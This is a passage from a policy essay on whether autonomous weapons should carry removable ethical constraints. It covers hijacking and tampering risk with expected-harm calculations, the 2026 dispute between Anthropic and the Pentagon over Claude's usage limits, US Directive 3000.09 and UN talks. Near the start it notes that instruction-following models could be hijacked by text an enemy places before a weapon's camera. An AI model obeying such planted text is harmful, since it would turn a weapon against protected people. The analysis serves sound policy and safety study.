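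Machine learning also changes the relationship between complexity and bugs. Research on that relationship, including the 1990 study that Klincewicz cites, concerned code people wrote. Most of a neural network's complexity is in its weights, and the program that runs them can be fairly short. A flaw in the weights usually makes the weapon misjudge what it sees without giving anyone else control of it. Models that take instructions in words are an exception, because they may follow text an enemy places in front of the camera, and deceiving them this way could amount to hijacking the weapon.

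Designers can also separate the complex software from the trigger. A large network could handle recognition while a small governor, mathematically verified like the geofence on Boeing's helicopter, controlled whether the weapon could fire. An intruder who exploited a bug in the network couldn't then authorise firing directly, but could still send the governor false evidence. The governor would be more dependable for rules that don't rely on the network, such as a ban on firing more than 20 minutes after launch.

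Bugs are also less certain to lead to hijacking than Klincewicz suggests. Most bugs don't let anyone take over a machine, and an intruder needs some way to reach the ones that do. He expects armies to eliminate the bugs that cause accidents but not the ones that hackers exploit. He has some reason to expect this, because bugs that cause accidents tend to show up in ordinary use, while hackers look for unusual conditions that nobody tested. But AI can now help find those conditions, and an army can use it before the weapon leaves the factory.

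Finally, a weapon without ethics may not be much simpler, because much of the complexity comes with autonomy. R1 had no ethics and still failed at a practical task, blowing up the battery it had gone to fetch. An unconstrained drone likewise has to find its way, recognise a tank, and avoid wasting itself on one that has already burned out.

How much software the constraint adds depends on the weapon. A cheap drone that attacks anything shaped like a propane tank needs little software, and would need much more to recognise surrender. A sophisticated drone that can already distinguish dozens of kinds of vehicle would need only a little more to recognise a red cross.

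### What a weak lock is good for

A removable ethical constraint could still prevent some mistaken attacks, just as a padlock keeps out most people because they haven't brought a bolt cutter. It could stop an operator who has misread a map, or a frightened crew who have mistaken an ambulance for an army lorry.

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Erica Neely, who studies the ethics of new technologies, considers it unreasonable to demand that robots be impossible to misuse. She points out that someone could drop a heavy object out of a window onto a person's head, but nobody tries to make all objects light. The comparison is weaker for weapons, because heavy objects have many harmless uses and missiles have very few.

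Arkin's case for the governor rests on a comparison with human soldiers. In "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems" he cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq. About a tenth said they had mistreated civilians, and fewer than half agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. A robot doesn't seek revenge for dead friends. It also doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target, even if the enemy shoots first. Klincewicz calls the absence of such psychological pressures a compelling moral reason to develop these weapons.

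But some of these advantages don't come from the constraint, since a drone without one doesn't panic or take revenge either. The constraint adds protection against a calm, accurate attack on people or places that the law protects. The comparison with soldiers therefore overstates the constraint's value if the real alternative is the same drone without it.

### Is the constraint a smoke screen?

Some critics think ethical constraints do harm even when they work and nobody hijacks the weapon. Fleischman regards the ethical governor as a cover for developing weapons that nobody should build. Noto La Diega calls artificial conscience a "marketing ruse" for making such weapons acceptable to the public. He asks which values a machine should apply when deciding whether to kill 600 civilians to hit 14 al-Qaeda leaders, and takes the lack of a good answer as a reason to ban the weapons.

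Noto La Diega also doubts that armies would want a cautious machine. Some scholars suggest that a robot should treat anyone it is unsure about as a civilian. He replies that this would make the robot much less effective, especially against fighters who don't wear uniforms, and so much less useful to the army.

Some people who build ethical machines accept part of this criticism. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who design robots to assist elderly people, write in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* that machines shouldn't act autonomously in any domain where people disagree about what is right. If people disagree about how to choose between 600 civilians and 14 terrorists, this rule would keep autonomous weapons out of many attacks.

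The charge that ethical software is a smoke screen is weak as a claim about motives. Klincewicz credits Arkin with warning against optimism about deploying ethical weapons soon, which someone trying to sell them would be unlikely to do. The US military paid for Arkin's ethical governor but then showed little interest in it. Russia and Ukraine have used autonomous weapons without adding ethical software to make them look respectable.

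The constraint could still have the effect that these critics fear, whatever its designers intended. Suppose that each unconstrained weapon does 3 units of harm to civilians and each constrained one does 2. An army with 1,000 unconstrained weapons does 3,000 units of harm. If a reluctant parliament agrees to pay for 2,000 weapons because they are constrained, the army does 4,000 units, although each weapon is safer. The extra weapons would reduce harm, however, if each replaced a soldier who would have done more than 2 units. Nobody has measured whether ethical software makes parliaments more willing to buy weapons, so the risk is real but its size is unknown.

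### Working out the balance

Klincewicz assumes without argument that hacked weapons would do much more harm than soldiers who break the rules. A rough calculation can at least show how much worse a hijacking would have to be for his conclusion to hold.

Let *B* be the harm that an intact constraint prevents, averaged over all the weapons that have one, and let *H* be the harm done by a hijacked weapon. Let *p*₀ be the chance that somebody hijacks a weapon without a constraint, and *p*₁ the chance that somebody hijacks one with it. The constraint prevents *B* unless a hijacker takes over, so its average benefit is (1 − *p*₁)*B*. Its cost is the harm from the additional hijackings. The constraint is worth having if

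(1 − *p*₁)*B* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*H*

Suppose that *B*, the harm an intact constraint prevents, is 1, and that adding the constraint raises the chance of a hijacking from 1% to 2%. The expected benefit is then 0.98. If a hijacked weapon does 50 times as much harm as *B*, the added risk increases expected harm by 0.5, and the constraint is worthwhile. If it does 100 times as much, expected harm increases by 1, and the constraint does slightly more harm than good.

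| Chance of hijacking without the constraint | Chance with it | The constraint is worthwhile if *H* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Any amount |
| 1% | 1.1% | 989 |
| 1% | 2% | 98 |
| 1% | 5% | About 24 |

A hijacking 100 times as harmful is plausible because *B* is an average, and most weapons never come near a hospital. Suppose that one unconstrained weapon in 100 would hit a protected building and kill ten people. A perfect constraint would then save an average of a tenth of a life per weapon, and a hijacker who killed ten people with one weapon would do 100 times as much harm. If one weapon in 20 would hit such a building, the ratio falls to 20.

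The balance gets worse if the constraint also helps the hijacker, who might reverse it as Vanderelst and Winfield did with their robot. If a hijacking does 50 units of harm without the constraint and 100 with it, and the chances are again 1% and 2%, the additional harm is

0.02 × 100 − 0.01 × 50 = 1.5

which is more than the benefit of 0.98.

Removing the constraint is much less serious than hijacking the weapon, because it only leaves the army with the weapon it would have had anyway. Suppose that hijackers take over 2% of the weapons, up from 1% without the constraint, and that owners remove the constraint from another 50%. These removals reduce the benefit from 0.98 to 0.48, and the constraint is still worthwhile if *H* is below 48. A constraint that doesn't make hijacking more likely does some good even when nine owners in ten remove it, provided that it costs little and doesn't lead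 anyone to buy more weapons.

Whether a removable constraint is better than none depends mostly on how much it increases the risk of hijacking, and nobody has published an estimate of that increase for a real weapon. Designers can keep the increase small by making the constraint simple and giving it no communications link of its own.

### When the owner removes it

These calculations assume that constraints are removed from weapons at random. But a state has most reason to remove a constraint when it wants to attack something the constraint blocks. If it removes the constraint from half of its weapons, that half may include nearly all the weapons that the constraint would have stopped from attacking protected people, so far more than half of the protection could be lost.

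Human soldiers can be an obstacle to a government that gives unlawful orders. Troops in the US and many other countries have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the US helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and Vietnamese villagers, and told his crew to shoot the Americans if they fired on the villagers. But Thompson was unusual, and soldiers killed hundreds of people in the massacre, so conscience is hardly a reliable safeguard either.

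A government can remove the ethical constraints from 10,000 identical drones with a software update, which requires the cooperation of only a few engineers. It can't remove a soldier's conscience this way. If one soldier refuses an order, the government has to find another who will obey, and either of them may later testify about it.

The developer may refuse to cooperate, as Anthropic did in 2026 when the US government wanted limits on Claude's military use lifted. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its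 restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept those two.

On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused. He pointed out that Claude was a danger to national security under one threat and essential to it under the other. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but argued that without proper oversight they couldn't be relied on to show the judgement that professional troops show every day. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but it hadn't accepted.

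In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department didn't want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. So much of the dispute was about who should decide. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label.

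The disputed limit on weapons was a contract term rather than a constraint inside a weapon. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limit and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model. The government's version of Claude also had weaker built-in safeguards than the commercial one. Software in the commercial version can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. In the government version, the software only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

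Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The court found that Anthropic couldn't do this because it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Without that access, the company also has no way to enforce its limits.

Michael also objected to the Pentagon needing something close to outside permission. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

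The courts have reached different conclusions about the government's response. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a supply chain risk label imposed under a different law. Built-in restrictions counted against the company in that case. The judges noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks.

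On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still going on in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

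Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon wouldn't have to accept its limits. The district court, which found for the company on most of its claims, said the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. Similarly, a state that can't get a constraint removed from one manufacturer's weapon can buy a different weapon that never had one.

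## What do the rules on weapons require?

No treaty or US policy requires autonomous weapons to have ethical constraints. The official rules on tampering are mostly meant to keep a weapon under its owner's control and its technology out of enemy hands.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Its first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers to include appropriate "safeties, anti-tamper mechanisms, and information assurance". The appropriate level of protection depended on how bad the consequences would be if the weapon attacked something by mistake or if "unauthorized parties" gained control of it.

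The next version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has nearly the same requirement. It replaces "information assurance" with "cybersecurity", which changes little more than the jargon. But designers now have to consider unauthorised people who interfere with a weapon's operation, as well as those who take control of it. A mechanic who secretly deleted a drone's list of protected sites would be interfering with its operation, even though the army still controlled the drone.

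Neither version sets a minimum standard, such as how many months a captured weapon must resist tampering in an enemy laboratory. The 2023 version lists many things that can make a weapon fail, including cyberattacks, jamming, decoys and infiltration of the supply chain. Capture isn't on the list, although it would probably fit under "other enemy countermeasures or actions".

The larger gap concerns the weapon's owner, because an army that removes a constraint from its own weapon isn't an unauthorised party. The directive also defines an unintended engagement largely by what commanders and operators meant to hit. A commander who deliberately sends a drone to bomb a hospital breaks the law of war, which the directive separately orders everyone to follow. But the drone has worked as intended, and nothing in the directive requires it to refuse.

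The 2023 version adds a requirement that officials verify, before the military fields a weapon, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, because software that recognises targets will make mistakes nobody predicted. But it would be hard to reconcile with ethical rules fixed permanently in a chip.

### Who checks

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. At the first review, the officials check that the design, including its anti-tamper mechanisms, minimises the chance and consequences of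 failure. At the second, they check that the developers have installed those mechanisms.

A rule about modifications comes closest to stopping a weapon's owner from removing its ethical constraints. If the military changes a weapon's algorithms or targets so much that it no longer matches what the officials approved, the officials have to review it again. Suppose they approved a drone partly because it aborts attacks near hospitals. A brigade that wanted to remove this feature would probably need their permission, which would be much harder to get than a technician's help.

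But those officials work for the owner and can give approval. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 clause drops that restriction, though another part of the directive still requires legal reviews.

The directive exempts some weapons from senior approval, such as supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a base. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon and doesn't cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. An experimental drone can still crash in enemy territory. The directive also doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, so it would not have covered the Dive-LD that Iran took, assuming the vehicle was unarmed.

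The public can see very little of the review process. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official refused to discuss individual weapons. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was still keeping quiet about its reviews that October.

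Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to report to it every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to notify it of any waivers. Secrecy about how a weapon detects tampering is reasonable, because the details would help an attacker. An enemy seems less likely to benefit from knowing how many weapons the officials had reviewed, or whether they had ever rejected one.

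### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the new version was due by early September. By early December there was no public sign of it, so the 2023 text was apparently still in force.

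Yearly reviews could help, because attack methods improve while a written standard stays the same, but they also give the Pentagon a chance each year to loosen the rules. Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried update could cut short testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He also warned that a foreign power might manipulate a hastily fielded American weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally would close its bases to US forces, a threat that discussions of captured weapons tend to miss.

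According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the new directive is supposed to make sure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, and the memorandum also seeks to stop vendors from disabling mission-critical systems without federal approval. A weapon that blocked a commander's attack on ethical grounds might have trouble meeting the first requirement. The second would rule out a kill switch controlled by the manufacturer, at least for the US military's own weapons.

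In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the existing review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would require weapons to let people intervene and take manual control, and to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

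A statute would be harder to bypass than a directive, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy but needs Congress to change the law. The target records could also help expose tampering by the owner. If a drone's records showed that it had stopped checking for hospitals in March, somebody would have to explain why. But the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to Liang. Manual control also gives anyone who captures a weapon another feature to try to exploit.

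### What the anti-tamper programme protects

The Pentagon has had an anti-tamper policy for all kinds of weapons since 1999, and the Air Force runs the programme for the whole department. The policy is meant to prevent or delay the exploitation of "critical program information", meaning whatever gives American forces their technical advantage. The Pentagon doesn't want an enemy to copy a radar, work out how to jam it, or learn enough from it to alter the system.

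An ethical constraint doesn't fit this purpose well, because it needs protection from alteration and the programme mainly protects secrets. The law of war is public, so an enemy who learned that a drone wouldn't bomb hospitals would gain little beyond a hint about where to hide. A programme manager deciding what to protect could reasonably rank the constraint near the bottom.

The constraint might still be harder to attack if it ran on the same sealed computer as the targeting software, because an attacker would have to get through protections that designers had installed to keep secrets. A cheap drone built from commercial parts may have no secrets to protect, and so no sealed computer.

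The policy also covers weapons the US exports. For these, the Pentagon treats the foreign buyer as a possible attacker, since the buyer might copy the technology or pass it on. A supplier could use the same protections to keep a buyer from removing an ethical constraint. There is no public evidence that the US has done this, and buyers who already resent depending on American software updates would probably object.

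### How well the military protected its weapons

Weapons don't always have the protection that the rules require. In October 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on cybersecurity tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Pentagon testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all of these weapons. One two-person team got into a weapon within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

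Some officials in charge thought their weapons were secure and dismissed the results as unrealistic. In one case, the developers had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier test. The GAO thought the tests probably understated the problem, because the testers had limited time and used fairly simple methods.

These results are old, and the GAO didn't name the weapons, so they can't show how well any autonomous weapon resists tampering today. They also mostly concern intrusion through networks. But the 2012 directive was in force for nearly the whole period, and an organisation that was careless about passwords was probably careless about physical tampering too. In 2021, the GAO examined five weapons contracts and found that three had contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them, which gave the contractors little reason to pay for protection.

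### Hacking and theft at the United Nations

In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risk that terrorist groups will get hold of the weapons.

The principle covers more of the threat than the American directive does, since it mentions acquisition by terrorists as well as interference. But it isn't binding, and it only calls for states to "consider" these risks. A defence ministry could follow it by discussing captured drones once and deciding that no affordable safeguard would help.

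The 2025 working draft by the convention's expert group included self-destruct, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation mechanisms among the ways to limit how long and how widely an autonomous weapon operates. The US had promoted the same mechanisms in a 2018 paper for the group, mainly because they reduce the danger to civilians from munitions left behind after a battle.

### Mines that stop working

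For more than a century, governments have required some weapons to disable themselves. Under a 1907 Hague convention, an unanchored naval mine had to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lost control of it. Torpedoes had to become harmless if they missed.

The most precise rules are in a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that makes it stop working, usually because a battery runs down for good, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may survive the first month but only 10 may still work after four. Assuming that the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup has to stop 99% of the mines that the first one missed:

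0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

| Rule | Weapon | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hague convention, 1907 | Unanchored naval contact mines | Harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control |
| Mines protocol, 1996 | Scattered anti-personnel mines | At most 10% left after 30 days, and 0.1% working after 120 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Weapons with a few large, self-guiding bomblets, which are exempt from the ban if they meet this and other conditions | Electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation in every bomblet |
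| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Autonomous weapons | "Appropriate" anti-tamper mechanisms |

The mine rules show that states can agree on exact figures for how often a safety mechanism may fail. An equivalent rule for drones might require that no more than one in 1,000 can still select targets a day after crashing.

A similar rule for drones would be much harder to test. An army can leave 10,000 mines in a field and count how many still work, because the farmers and children the rule protects won't try to keep the mines working. Someone who captures a drone wants it to work, and can recharge its battery, replace a part or stop its clock. A mechanism that passed every test this year could also fail against a method discovered next year. At most, a government could reasonably require that the drone withstand a skilled team, with several copies to practise on, for a stated number of weeks.

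Deactivation would also have to go further in a drone than in a mine, where a dead battery is usually enough. The drone would have to erase the key to its targeting software.

### The November 2026 conference

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the expert group's work. Most wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, but the US and Russia were opposed, and the convention works by consensus. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the members gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

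Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text got weaker during the last night. At about 2 a.m., the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold, who wants binding rules, harshly criticizes the result, while the Swiss diplomat who presided called it a significant step forward.

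The dispute was about legal force and doesn't seem to have had much to do with tampering. The mandate allows rules on hacking, capture or self-deactivation but doesn't commit the group to any, so the group could take up the mechanisms in its 2025 draft.

### Would better safeguards change anyone's mind?

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. According to JURIST, their main argument is that governments didn't write the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

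Better tamper resistance would do little to answer this. If the objection is that a machine shouldn't decide whom to kill, it applies just as much to a machine whose ethical rules nobody can remove. Similarly, the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines bans even those that reliably destroy themselves, because a mine can't tell a soldier from a child during the weeks when it is live.

Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, while the US prefers voluntary standards. Both positions leave each state to judge its own weapons. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already requires many states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal to use. According to the Red Cross's commentary on that rule, a state doesn't have to analyse every possible misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. A lawyer could therefore approve a drone because its constraint makes it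 lawful in normal use, without asking what would happen if a militia removed the constraint.

Human Rights Watch, which supports a treaty, considers the 2023 American directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Other national standards are no more specific about captured weapons. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several, including Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It also notes that 42 states, not including Australia, called in September 2025 for meaningful human control. These phrases describe what a weapon's rightful users should do and don't cover what the weapon should do once someone else has it.

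A ban would reduce the danger from captured weapons more directly, since nobody can capture a weapon that was never built. But it would work only if the states that make these weapons accepted it. Løvold thinks supporters will now have to pursue a treaty outside the convention, as campaigners did with anti-personnel mines. The US and Russia never joined the mine treaty and could stay out of this one too.

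A narrower rule on captured weapons might be easier to agree on. The US and Russia both accepted the 2019 principle on hacking and terrorism, and neither wants its drones turned against its troops. States could require weapons to erase their targeting keys after a crash without first agreeing on whether machines should select targets.

Checking that states had complied would be difficult. Inspectors could test a sample drone by crashing it, but to confirm that the drones in service had the same software, they would need to look inside those drones' computers. The better the computers' tamper resistance, the less inspectors could see without the owner's help.
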